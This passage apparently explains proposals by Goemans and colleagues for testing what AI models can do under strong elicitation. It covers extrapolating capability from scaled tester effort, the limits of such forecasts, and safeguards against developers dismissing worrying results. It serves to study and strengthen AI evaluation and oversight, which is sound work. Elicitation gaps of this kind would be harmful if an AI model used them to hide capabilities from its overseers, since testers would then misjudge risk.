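For AI research, where the users are the developer's own staff, the standard might be, say, ten experienced engineers working for three months with every internal tool, and a million dollars of inference for each important problem. Testers would then have to estimate what such a team could achieve, though they might not need to spend that much themselves. One way is to have several teams work on the same model with different amounts of effort and measure how much the results improve as effort increases. If the horizon grew by 20% each time the effort quadrupled, a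 team with 64 times the testers' effort could expect a horizon about 1.7 times as long (1.2³). The testers could then set *E* at 1.7 based on a measurement instead of a guess.

The estimate would be least reliable for new kinds of scaffold, because an invention can improve performance more than the trend in effort suggests. Goemans and colleagues also say that it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on such forecasts. Even with a well-chosen standard, developers may not be able to anticipate everything users could get a model to do.

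Outside testers could help if developers gave them better access. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies work with each other, independent testers and governments to build stronger methods. If commercial secrecy prevents that, a developer could assign some of its own research engineers to the test for a fixed period, with outsiders watching. The engineers would know the tools, but they would also have a stake in the release, so the developer should fix their time and budget in advance. Otherwise, the company could dismiss a worrying result by deciding that nobody would realistically put in so much effort.
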